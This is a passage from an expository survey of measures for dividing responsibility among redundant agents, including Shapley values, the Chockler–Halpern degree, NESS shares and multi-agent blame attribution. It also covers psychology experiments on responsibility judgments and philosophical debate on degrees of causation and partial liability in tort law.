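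To apply this to responsibility, we must specify what the agents outside S do. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of AI agents, defines v(S) as the outcome when the agents in S follow their learned policies and the others follow a baseline policy. In a threshold case, the natural baseline is not acting, so v(S) is 1 if S contains at least q of the agents who acted, and 0 otherwise.

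The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the members' values add up to v(N), so the rule divides the whole total and no more.
- Symmetry: two members who would add the same amount to every subset have equal values.
- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any subset has a value of 0.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, meaning two functions v and w for the same members, each member's value is the sum of their values in the two games.

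In the threshold case, the agents who acted are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their values equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1. Each of the n agents therefore gets 1/n. Counting the orders in which the agents could join gives the same answer, since an agent completes a sufficient set only if it joins in place q, which happens in 1/n of the orders.

The Shapley value gives each of a thousand lifters 1/1000 of the responsibility, whether the job takes two people or 999. The Chockler–Halpern degree depends on the threshold, and is 1/999 if the job takes two people and 1/2 if it takes 999.

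### A committee with unequal members

The measures differ more when the agents are not alike. Braham and van Hees describe a committee of five that adopts a proposal if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour.

If the votes arrive in random order, voter 1 completes a sufficient set by arriving first, second or third, because at most two others have voted by then. Voter 1's Shapley value is therefore 3/5. In the remaining orders, the third of the other four voters to arrive completes the set, so these four share the other 2/5 and get 1/10 each. Starting with all five votes and withdrawing them in random order until the proposal fails gives the same values.

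Braham and van Hees prefer a measure based on the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The test counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. To find an agent's NESS share, one counts the sufficient sets in which the agent is critical and divides by the sum of these counts for all the agents. One can also count only minimal sufficient sets, in which every member is critical.

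| Measure | Voter 1 | Each of voters 2–5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3/5 | 1/10 | 1 |
| NESS share, counting every set in which the voter is critical | 11/23 | 3/23 | 1 |
| NESS share, counting only minimal sufficient sets | 1/13 | 3/13 | 1 |
| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The Shapley value and the NESS share in the second row both depend on how often a voter is critical. Voter 1 is critical in eleven sets of votes, and each of the others is critical in three. The NESS share gives all these sets the same weight. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of earlier voters. This favours a voter who needs little help, because the one case in which voter 1 votes first counts as much as the six in which two others have already voted.

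Counting only minimal sets ranks voter 1 last, because a vote that is sufficient by itself belongs to only one minimal set. The Chockler–Halpern degree is the same for all five voters because the smallest group that could have defeated the proposal consists of voter 1 and any two of the others. The Shapley value seems reasonable for dividing a fine, but the equal degrees are useful as a reminder that voter 1 could not have stopped the proposal alone either.

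### Group blameworthiness

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, apply the same two steps to blame. They imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, decides that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too, so the fish die out.

An earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner makes each fisherman almost blameless. It starts with how much the agent would have expected each alternative action to reduce the probability of the outcome. The definition multiplies each reduction by 1 − c/M, where c is the alternative's extra cost and M is a constant that determines how much cost matters. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest result. One fisherman's restraint would hardly have changed the probability, so each one's blameworthiness is close to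 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore consider what a group could have done by coordinating, for example by lobbying for catch limits or installing sensors. The group's blameworthiness is again how much it could have reduced the probability of the outcome, discounted for the effort and expense of coordinating. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination may be so difficult that the group is hardly to blame. If an effective system of fines would have been easy to set up, the group is very much to blame, even if none of the fishermen wanted one. The Shapley value then divides the blame of the full group among its members. If the group's blame is 1 and the hundred fishermen are identical, each gets 1/100. Each share is small, but the shares now add up to 1.

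In a second example, a committee of seven needed four votes to pass a bill, and five members voted against it. One of them believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost her another 2,000. Pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chance of passing by about 0.453. After the discount for cost, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, hers would have been 0.120 and the group's would have stayed the same.

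A member who held the first set of beliefs but voted yes still gets 0.022, presumably because she too could have put pressure on the others. A member's blame can rise while the group's falls. If the pressure adds only 3n points, the group's blameworthiness drops to 0.317, but the first member's rises to 0.079 because her vote now matters more. All these numbers are relative to one person's beliefs and costs, so adding up the blame of seven members with different beliefs would not give the blame of any group.

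Friedenberg and Halpern call their two steps separable, so one could accept the division without accepting their account of the group's blame. They also mention Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to accidents in which the damage each person does depends on what earlier people did. The results seemed to agree well with some existing case law.

### Responsibility without beliefs about other people

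The fishermen's excuse depended on what each expected the others to do. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, want to rule out such excuses, particularly in climate policy. They assign probabilities to chance events but treat other people's free choices as ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities. Their measures apply directly to any group or single person, so they don't need to divide a group's responsibility among its members.

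They propose four pairs of measures. In each pair, one measure is for backward responsibility, for what has happened, and the other is for forward responsibility, to prevent what might happen. The backward measures add up one of the following quantities over all the choices that the group made:

- Variant 1: the increase in the guaranteed probability of the bad outcome, which is the probability that remains even if everyone acts as well as possible from then on.
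- Variant 2: the increase in the lowest worst-case probability that the group could ensure by planning well.
- Variant 3: the risk taken, which is the most that the choice could have increased the probability in any scenario the group could not rule out.
- Variant 4: negligence, which is the risk taken minus the smallest risk that any available choice would have involved.

Suppose a bad option wins a majority vote against an acceptable one. Under variants 1 and 2, only groups containing a majority of the voters can be responsible. Under variants 3 and 4, each individual voter who chose the bad option has backward responsibility 1, whatever the margin, because the others might have been evenly split. A poll predicting a landslide does not reduce this. The same applies to the jogger's three rescuers if none of them can see whether the others are really lifting. In these cases, variants 3 and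 4 therefore give each redundant agent full responsibility rather than a fraction. They give intermediate values when chance plays a part. For example, if a randomly drawn ballot decides the election, each of N voters who chose the bad option has responsibility 1/N.

All four variants satisfy two conditions that Heitzig and Hiller say rule out equal division and power indices. The first is that a group's responsibility stays the same if a single agent takes over the choices of two of its members. The second is that it stays the same if a natural process with the same possible consequences replaces an agent outside the group. Equal division violates the second condition. Two arsonists whose fires each suffice to burn down a house get 1/2 each, but if lightning replaces one of them, the other is the only agent left and gets 1. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. A court dividing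 damages can't collect a share from lightning, but for assigning blame, it matters that the remaining arsonist did nothing worse than before.

Heitzig and Hiller test eleven further conditions, and no variant satisfies them all. One condition requires that, without uncertainty, some group be responsible for any avoidable bad outcome. Another requires that every group be able to act in a way that guarantees it no backward responsibility. Variant 3 satisfies only the first of these and variant 4 only the second. The conflict appears in simple majority votes with three or more options, where any ballot might turn out to be the wrong one. In these votes, variant 3 gives small minorities full responsibility however they vote, while variant 4 gives them none.

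Variant 1 satisfies both conditions, but it assigns no responsibility to someone who fires a possibly loaded gun at a prisoner if the gun turns out to be empty. Variants 2, 3 and 4 violate another condition, that a group is never less responsible than a smaller group within it. For example, if one member takes a risk that another makes harmless, the risk-taker is responsible but the pair is not.

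In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) calculate a value for each decision by each member and then combine these values into the group's responsibility. They show that some plausible lower bounds on the members' values are incompatible with some plausible upper bounds. They therefore offer two measures, one for each set of bounds.

### Dividing only what the agents could have avoided

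Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also use the Shapley value, but they exclude from the total any probability of a bad outcome that the agents could not have avoided. They define the attributable value as the probability of the outcome under the agents' actual strategies minus the lowest probability that all the agents could have achieved together. If turning left makes a car late for certain and turning right makes it late with probability 0.2, the attributable value when the car turns left is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

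For a subset of the agents, v is the probability of the outcome if its members keep their actual strategies and everyone else does their best to prevent it. Mu and Najib's main example is two cars approaching a snowy junction. If it brakes, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. The four values are:

- v(both) = 1
- v(car 1) = 0.6, since car 2 would have braked
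- v(car 2) = 0.2, since car 1 would have braked
- v(∅) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Car 1 adds 0.48 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its degree of responsibility is 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its degree is 0.24. Car 1 is more responsible because its braking would have been more likely to work. The degrees add up to 0.88, the attributable value, and the remaining 0.12 is due to the snow.

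Mu and Najib prove efficiency (for the attributable value), symmetry and the null player property. They also claim that an agent's responsibility for "A or B" never exceeds the sum of its responsibilities for A and for B, and that describing an avoidable outcome more broadly never lowers an agent's responsibility for it. Both claims are false. Suppose one person opens a sluice and another directs the water into the left field rather than the right one. Each has degree 1/2 for flooding the left field and 0 for flooding the right field, which stayed dry. But for flooding either field, the person at the sluice has degree 1 and the other has 0, because the water would have flooded a field wherever it went. These degrees seem right, so the mistake is in the general claims, not the measure.

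### Is additivity a reasonable axiom?

Braham and van Hees prefer their NESS shares to the Shapley value partly because they doubt additivity. They argue that combining two situations creates a new structure of causes, and that there is no reason to assume the contributions in it are a function of the contributions in the original two. In the sluice example, nobody could work out the shares for "either field" from the shares for each field alone.

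Additivity is about adding amounts, which is different from joining two outcomes with "or". If the same people cause one loss of $100 and another of $200, it is reasonable for each person's share of the $300 to equal the sum of their shares of the two losses. Otherwise, their payments could depend on whether a court hears the claims together. This argument supports additivity for dividing damages, but it has little force for a single event such as one bank failure.

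Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without additivity in 1985, by proving that it is the only rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Friedenberg and Halpern use these three axioms. Strong monotonicity means that if a member adds at least as much to every subset in one situation as in another, their share must be at least as large in the first situation.

NESS shares violate this. Suppose the committee of five now requires at least three votes to pass a proposal, including at least two from voters 3, 4 and 5. Voter 2 is critical in the same three sets as before and still has a Shapley value of 1/10. But the others are now critical more often in total, so voter 2's NESS share falls from 3/23 to 3/27. Braham and van Hees could reply that this comparison, too, is between two different causal structures, but they would still have to explain why voter 2's share should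 shrink when voter 2's part in the decision is unchanged.

For identical agents, none of this matters, because symmetry and efficiency alone are enough to give each of them 1/n.

### The price of dividing everything

Efficiency is therefore the more important assumption in the threshold case, and it too has critics. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, with no definite part of it due to any one ingredient. If blame is sometimes like this, a group can be blameworthy even though there is no correct way to divide its blame.

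Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, identify a more practical drawback. They divide among a team's agents the difference between the reward the team obtained and the best it could have obtained. They want a measure never to blame an agent more for switching to a policy that serves the team at least as well, given what the others actually do. They prove that no measure can have this property together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player property.

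The Shapley value lacks this property because it also considers how useful the agent would have been if its partners had behaved better. In one simulation, an agent could override its partner's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The blame that the Shapley value assigned to this agent was not lowest when the agent responded optimally to its partner's actual behaviour. Punishing agents according to their Shapley values could therefore discourage them from compensating for one another's mistakes.

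In another simulation, four agents all kept choosing the wrong one of two actions, and the team would have succeeded if at least m of them had chosen the other. The surplus is m − 1, the number of agents who could have switched without preventing the failure. A but-for measure assigned each agent blame for the entire loss when m was 1 and assigned no blame when m was 2. The total Shapley blame was the same for every m.

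Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It takes each non-empty subset of agents, finds how much of the loss its members could have avoided together, and divides that amount equally among the members who can ever make a difference. An agent's blame is its average share over all these subsets. If m of four identical agents must act differently to avoid the loss, the total blame is the whole loss when m is 1, and 11/15, 1/3 and 1/15 of it when m is 2, 3 and 4. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure responds to the surplus, but it can leave part of the loss unassigned.

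### How hard it is to compute

The Shapley formula has a term for every subset of the other agents, so with a thousand agents it has about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ terms for each agent. Mu and Najib's algorithm goes through the subsets one by one and keeps only a running total. Its memory use therefore grows polynomially, which puts the problem in PSPACE, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of agents. Mu and Najib also show that equilibria can be found in PSPACE for agents who weigh their rewards against their responsibility, if the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states.

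When all the agents are identical, symmetry and efficiency give their values without adding up any terms. The calculation is also manageable when there are only a few types of agent. With 500 agents of one type and 500 of another, there are only 501 × 501, or about 251,000, combinations to consider. If every agent is different, one can estimate the values by drawing random orders of the agents and recording which agent completes a sufficient set in each. For a share of about one in a thousand, 100,000 random orders give a standard error of about a tenth of the share.

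## How people judge and act when their contribution is not needed

Psychologists have asked people to rate the responsibility of group members in many situations where more people contributed than the outcome needed, mostly to test the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility. This measure is lower the further a member is from being critical. People's ratings can't settle how we ought to assign responsibility, but a court or a company would struggle to use a measure that most people find plainly wrong.

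### Closeness to being critical

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reviews two earlier experiments and adds a third. In the first, each member of a team of four estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. In one version, the team won if at least one estimate was exactly right. In another, it lost if any estimate was off by more than 2. When more players succeeded or failed than the result required, participants gave a player less credit or blame the more teammates' results would have had to change before that player's own result decided the outcome. But they also blamed a player more for being off by 4 than for being off by 3, although both errors exceeded the limit.

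Participants might simply have been dividing the blame among more people. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The second experiment tested it with a team that won only if C, D and at least one of A and B completed a task. Suppose A fails along with two others, and the team loses. If C was the one who succeeded, A's degree is 1/2, because A would have been critical if D had succeeded too. If B was the one who succeeded, A's degree is only 1/4, because B had already done what A failed to do. Equal division gives A 1/3 in both cases, but participants blamed A more when C had succeeded. (The Shapley value fits this comparison too, since A's value is 1/6 if C succeeded and 0 if B did.)

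In the third experiment, 40 participants rated player A's responsibility for 36 team results from 0 to 100. In one set of results, the team needed A, B and at least one of C and D to succeed, and A failed every time. A's average ratings were 82 and 90 in two cases where A was critical, 58 when the degree was 1/2, and 48 when it was 1/3. The ratings followed the order that the degree predicts, but they fell more slowly than the degree did, and they dropped most when A stopped being critical.

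### Votes in a committee

Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum tested Halpern's measure on a larger set of cases in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*. They showed 208 people how committees of three or five members had voted on a policy. The researchers varied the members' parties, the party that supported the policy, the number of votes it needed and who voted for it. Removing duplicates and cases in which most members voted against their own party left 170 situations. In one, a policy supported by the Democrats needed two votes to pass. One Democrat voted for it, and another Democrat and a Republican voted against it. Participants rated how responsible each of the two opponents was for the policy's failure.

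Each participant saw 17 situations and rated only members whose vote matched the outcome, which gave 250 average ratings. The ratings rose with the degree of responsibility at every threshold, whether or not the policy passed. However, members with the same degree did not all get the same rating. Among critical voters, participants gave the highest ratings to those who voted differently from everyone else.

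The researchers fitted a regression with five predictors:

- the member's degree of responsibility;
- the proportion of the committee that voted the same way;
- whether the member voted as their party would suggest;
- how necessary the member's support had looked before the vote;
- whether the policy passed.

Together the predictors explained 62% of the variation in the average ratings (a correlation of 0.79). With the other predictors held fixed, raising the degree from 1/5 to 1 added about 12 points to the rating. Going from a lone vote to a unanimous one in a committee of five lowered it by about 22 points, so the number of others who voted the same way mattered more than the degree. Party had a much smaller effect, of about 4 points.

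Gerstenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of the other votes to how unexpected a vote was, since people tend to see abnormal events as stronger causes. Participants may also have felt that responsibility was spread over everyone who contributed, as in the Shapley value of 1/n, where n is the number of members who voted the same way. The design does little to separate these explanations. Participants were clearly not dividing a fixed total, though, because average ratings mostly lay between 40 and 90 even when all five members had voted the same way.

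An unlikely contribution may seem less important when the outcome is overdetermined. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) report that when a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. But if either result would have been enough and both occur, people give the higher rating to heads, the more probable result.

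In these votes, no member was more than four changes away from being critical, so the results support the degree's ordering only for small surpluses. They don't show whether people distinguish a surplus of 500 from one of 5,000.

### How necessary a member looked beforehand

People's ratings sometimes contradict the degree of responsibility. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough, each member was critical and has degree 1. If all four had to succeed, each has degree 1/4. Yet Lagnado and colleagues found that participants held one member, player A, more responsible when all four had to succeed.

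They conclude that people also consider how necessary a member looked before anyone acted. (They call this "criticality" and use "pivotal" for what we have been calling critical.) One way to define this prior necessity is

1 − P(team succeeds | A fails) / P(team succeeds | A succeeds).

If everyone must succeed, the team has no chance without A, so A's prior necessity is 1. If either of two players is enough and the other has a 50% chance of succeeding, A's prior necessity is 1/2. A simpler rule gives very similar results for these games. It assigns 1 to a player the team can't do without and divides 1 equally among players who can substitute for one another. Participants' direct answers about how critical A was for each team had a correlation of 0.97 with this rule, but only 0.62 with the probability that A's performance would decide the result.

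Prior necessity has a large effect on responsibility ratings even when the degree stays the same. In two cases where A's degree was 1/2, participants rated A's responsibility at 25 when the team could have won without A and at 66 when it could not. The table shows how well each predictor, alone or in combination, matched the ratings across the whole experiment.

| Predictor | Correlation with ratings |
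|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 0.77 |
| But-for test | 0.74 |
| Prior necessity (simple rule) | 0.67 |
| Prior probability of being critical | 0.59 |
| Degree of responsibility and prior necessity | 0.90 |
| But-for test and prior necessity | 0.89 |

The degree of responsibility predicts people's judgments here only slightly better than the but-for test, partly because the two gave very similar predictions for the chosen games, with a correlation of 0.97. The triangle game and the committee votes give better evidence that people make finer distinctions, because ratings there still varied among members who were not critical.

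Prior necessity also helps to explain the bystander effect, the best-known case of diffusion of responsibility. When several people witness an attack that any one of them could stop, each feels less responsible for helping than a lone witness would. If nobody helps, every bystander is critical, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many are present. But each additional bystander makes the others seem less necessary beforehand.

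### When each act alone is enough for harm

For harmful outcomes, prior necessity can reverse the effect of overdetermination. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, repeated the team experiment with three other stories. In one, 30 participants judged players who could each take some money, at the risk of cancelling a bonus for the whole group. Participants rated players who took money as more responsible when one taker was enough to cancel the bonus than when it was cancelled only if everyone took money.

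Suppose four players all take the money. Each player's degree of responsibility is 1/4 if one taker is enough to ruin the bonus, and 1 if all four are needed. The Shapley value is 1/4 in both cases. Neither measure matches the judgments of the participants, who considered the players more responsible when each could have ruined the bonus alone. Prior necessity does match, because when one taker is enough, the group can keep the bonus only if every player refrains.

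Lagnado and Gerstenberg compare this with an earlier study by Spellman and Kincannon, in which two people simultaneously shoot a third. Participants rated each shooter as more of a cause when either shot alone would have killed the victim than when both were needed. The shooting comparison has a flaw, since a shot that can kill by itself is presumably better aimed or more damaging. The money game avoids this flaw because the players do exactly the same thing under both rules.

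Of the other two stories, one was about players contributing to a shared fund and the other about components of a machine. Average ratings in all three new versions correlated closely with those for the original team game (0.89 to 0.95). People therefore seem to apply similar principles to team members and to machine parts, which have no duties or intentions. But individuals differed widely. The estimated weight each participant gave to prior necessity rather than the degree ranged from 0 to 1, with averages between 0.34 and 0.55. Some people apparently judged only by what a member could be expected to contribute, and others only by how close the member came to making a difference.

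### Replacements who never acted

A contribution can also be unnecessary because someone else was ready to make it. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) describe a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor (*If not me, then who?*). All three help and the ship gets built. None of them is surplus, but the village may have other carpenters who could have taken over. If replacement i would have been available with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one would have been available is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people would hold a contributor less responsible the higher this chance was.

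In the first experiment, 50 people judged craftspeople and another 50 judged gears in a machine, with up to three possible replacements for each. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement made the largest difference. The effect was small on the 100-point scale. For 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople, a model in which replacements made no difference fitted better. One participant wrote that the ship needed all three trades, so all three shared equally in its success regardless of how many replacements were available.

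This experiment alone can't show that people imagine a replacement stepping in. As Wu and Gerstenberg note, the Chockler–Halpern degree also falls with each added replacement, because all of them would have to be unavailable for the contributor to be critical. Their later experiments therefore varied how likely each replacement was to be available, and their model again predicted the ratings better than models based only on what actually happened. The ship was always a success in these experiments, so they don't show how much a replacement reduces blame for harm.

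### What an average rating of 50 means

An average rating of 50 can arise because half the participants answered 0 and half answered 100, even if nobody thought the agent was half responsible. O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment*, reanalysed four studies of causal judgement and found that most ratings on continuous scales were categorical, with some in between. In a new experiment, people tended to give intermediate ratings when they were unsure and more categorical ones when they were confident. An intermediate rating can therefore reflect uncertainty about whether something was a cause rather than a belief that it was partly a cause.

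The same problem probably affects the team games. When player A's average rating was 48, the standard deviation was about 34. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of only 29, so many participants must have answered near the ends of the scale. The average still shows that participants as a group assigned less responsibility in that case than in others, but it doesn't reliably show what a typical participant thought.

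In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues varied how many businesses dumped waste and how many it took to contaminate the water. According to Illari and colleagues, participants rated each business as less of a cause when there were more of them, but were no less confident, so uncertainty does not fully explain the lower ratings. Some were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. This is the most relevant result for redundant agents, because it suggests that at least some people think of each contributor as a smaller cause when there are many.

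Higher ratings for surprising votes could partly reflect greater certainty that those votes mattered. *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2021) found, in a sample of 3,020 people, that how normal an event is also affects people's confidence in their causal judgements.

### Choosing to cause harm when others may cause it anyway

All these experiments asked people to judge others. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people act when they may not be critical themselves. They offered 252 participants, mainly students, €10 each for agreeing to the killing of healthy laboratory mice. (The laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice as surplus, so the experiment saved some of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

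In one experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to take money and let a mouse die, and 46.0% took it. Another 128 people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight of a group's mice died if at least one member took the money. In these groups 58.6% took it, and every group lost all its mice. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a second experiment found a larger one. Participants could keep €10 or give it up so that a children's cancer charity received €15 per person. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. Another 120 people decided in groups of eight, where the charity received nothing if even one member kept the money, and 58.3% kept it. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the proportion keeping the money rose to 70.8% in the groups but hardly changed among those deciding alone.

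Falk and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Refusing the money in a group saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Someone who cares only about consequences will therefore multiply the value of the mice by the probability that all the others refuse, and take the €10 if the result is worth less than that. Each person who reasons this way makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal will matter, so selfish choices can spread. Participants who thought they were less likely to be critical were more likely to kill (a rank correlation of −0.54). About 18% of those who thought they had no chance of being critical still refused.

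Participants might also have justified taking the money by convincing themselves that the others were selfish. To check this, the researchers asked 87 uninvolved people to predict the choices in the charity experiment, and their average estimate did not differ significantly from the participants' own. Both groups greatly overestimated the chance that a participant would be critical, which was only about 0.2% given how often people actually kept the money. It is harder to rule out that people kept the money because they disliked giving up €10 while others in their group kept theirs.

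The clearest evidence comes from a version of the charity experiment in which 240 people chose one after another, knowing what earlier members of their group had done. In the first round, 43.3% of those who chose first kept the money, about the same share as when people decided alone. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed also kept the money. Only two of the 30 groups preserved their donation.

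This behaviour does not fit the Chockler–Halpern degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed. The median participant in the mouse groups put the chance of being critical at about 10%, so refusing would save 0.8 mice on average, slightly fewer than the one mouse a person deciding alone can save. But if the other seven are equally likely to take the money and decide independently, the same belief gives each person who takes it a degree of blame of about 0.41. Multiplied by eight mice, that is 3.3, compared with 1 for killing a single mouse alone. People trying to keep this kind of blame low should have been more reluctant to kill in a group, unless they thought eight deaths were less than about 2.4 times as bad as one. Participants were more willing to kill in a group, which is what we would expect if they cared mainly about whether refusing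 would save the mice.

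## Whether causal contribution comes in degrees at all

All the measures described so far assume that an act can contribute more or less to an outcome. Some philosophers deny this. In their view, an act either is one of the causes of an outcome or isn't, and the measures capture something other than degree of causation. Psychology experiments can't easily settle the question, because people sometimes give an intermediate rating when they are unsure whether an act was a cause, as O'Neill and colleagues found.

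### The case for degrees

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that two causes of the same outcome can differ in how much they contribute. People usually doubt this because most theories of causation cover only whether something is a cause. Demirtas replies that a belief is also either justified or not, yet some beliefs are better justified than others. The main theories of causation also leave room for degrees. If causing means transferring energy, a strong person who carries one end of a marble table alone contributes more than either of the two people sharing the other end. If causation depends on what would not have happened otherwise, someone who picks 600 of a thousand apples accounts for more of the result than someone who picks 400. If causing an outcome means raising its probability, a heavy rainstorm contributes more to a car crash than slightly outdated glasses.

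One might still doubt that causal contribution comes in degrees when every contribution is necessary. If it takes ten teenagers to push a boulder down a hill, none of them seems more of a cause than the others, even if one is stronger. Demirtas answers with an example in which a tank needs ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven, Timmy pours in three, and nobody else has any. Both contributions are necessary, but it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

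Demirtas also argues that denying degrees would make it harder to explain why we compare causes. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, and someone who is often late for work needs to know whether the main cause is traffic or bad driving before deciding to move house. A single graded notion of causation would make sense of all these questions, though perhaps each is really about something else.

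In most of these examples the contributors differ in something we can measure separately, such as energy or apples. Identical agents don't differ in this way, so if one of thirty lifters contributes less than one of three, it can only be because of what the other lifters did. Bernstein (2017), in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, considers a comparison of this kind. Two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot a victim at the same time. One bullet is enough to kill an ordinary victim, but it takes two to kill a hardy one. The assassins do the same thing with the same intentions in both cases, and the victim dies in both. Does each assassin contribute more to the death of the ordinary victim or the hardy one?

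If we think of causes as producing their effects, each assassin made the whole causal contribution in the ordinary case and only half of it in the hardy case. If we think of effects as depending on their causes, each contributed more in the hardy case, because either assassin could have saved the hardy victim by not shooting, while neither could have saved the ordinary one. Bernstein does not choose between these answers. She finds it plausible that agents are morally responsible in proportion to their causal contribution, but concludes that this principle is indeterminate because there is no clear rule for which kind of causation to use. Either answer also makes responsibility partly a matter of luck, because the assassins have no control over how hardy their victim is. The same applies to any measure that depends on the surplus, since agents rarely control how many others act.

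### Kaiserman's measure

In *Causal Contribution in War* (2020), Beebee and Kaiserman set out a measure of causal contribution that Kaiserman had proposed earlier. They compare causing an event to writing a book. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote *Good Omens* together, and it makes no sense to say that one authored it more than the other, but one may have contributed more of the ideas. Similarly, a set of events collectively causes an outcome if the events are jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and no smaller selection of them would suffice. Whether a set causes an outcome is a yes-or-no matter, but its members can contribute unequally.

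The measure compares how close each member came to being sufficient by itself. If the events X₁, …, Xₘ together caused Y, the contribution of Xᵢ is

P(Y | Xᵢ, b) / [P(Y | X₁, b) + … + P(Y | Xₘ, b)],

where P(Y | Xᵢ, b) is the objective probability of the outcome given that event and the background conditions b. The contributions of the members of one set always add up to 1.

Suppose that a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash. The driver was so drunk that almost any distraction would have been enough, so the probability of a crash given the drunkenness was 0.9. The storm was mild, and the probability given the storm was only 0.2. The drunkenness therefore contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the storm about 0.18. (Kaiserman's 2017 article on liability had two of the equations the wrong way round, and *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) gives these figures.)

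Suzy's seven gallons and Timmy's three fill the tank only together. On this measure, if the two were equally likely to pour, each contributed 1/2, even though Suzy poured more. The availability of replacements matters more than the amount each person adds. If many drivers could have taken a truckload of munitions to the front, the resulting threat was likely even without the driver who went, so the other causes came closer to being sufficient and that driver's contribution was small. A driver who was the only one willing to go may have contributed a lot by doing the same thing. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that degrees of contribution can't support a neat moral line between soldiers and civilians, or even between people who drive munitions trucks and people who tighten screws on tanks.

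They separately calculate an event's contribution to each set of events that caused the outcome. An overdetermined outcome has more than one such set. In a threshold case with identical agents, any q of those who acted form such a set, and by symmetry each member contributes 1/q to it. The table compares this with two of the earlier measures.

| Case | Chockler–Halpern degree | Kaiserman's measure, within each set | Shapley value |
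|---|---|---|---|
| Two assassins, one bullet enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two assassins, both bullets needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three lifters, two needed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A hundred assassins, one bullet enough | 1/100 | 1 | 1/100 |
| n agents, q needed | 1/(n − q + 1) | 1/q | 1/n |

Each possible answer to Bernstein's question thus follows from one of the measures. The Chockler–Halpern degree is higher when the victim is hardy, Kaiserman's measure is higher when the victim is ordinary, and the Shapley value is the same for both. The first two differ because, in these cases, the Chockler–Halpern degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome, while Kaiserman's measure is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that could have produced it. Bernstein notes that many people think each of a hundred assassins is less responsible because there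 are so many of them. Kaiserman's measure can reflect this only if one averages over all the sets, including those the agent doesn't belong to, which gives 1/n.

### Paying for part of a loss

Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, usually holds a defendant liable for all of a loss or none of it. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. His premise is that tort law exists to do corrective justice, which requires wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. If the crash cost a pedestrian $10,000, the drunk driver would owe about $8,200. The pedestrian would have to bear the rest, because no one is liable for the storm's contribution.

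Open Casebook's *XIV. Causation* explains that the traditional rule for several wrongdoers is joint and several liability, under which each can be liable for up to 100% of the harm. The other wrongdoers then bear the risk that one of them can't pay, whereas under partial liability the victim bears it. With a thousand contributors, a victim under partial liability might also have to bring a thousand claims for small amounts. Still, the law has moved in Kaiserman's direction in some places. Barker and Steele's *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* (2015) examines a recent shift in several common law jurisdictions towards proportionate liability, under which each wrongdoer pays only a share.

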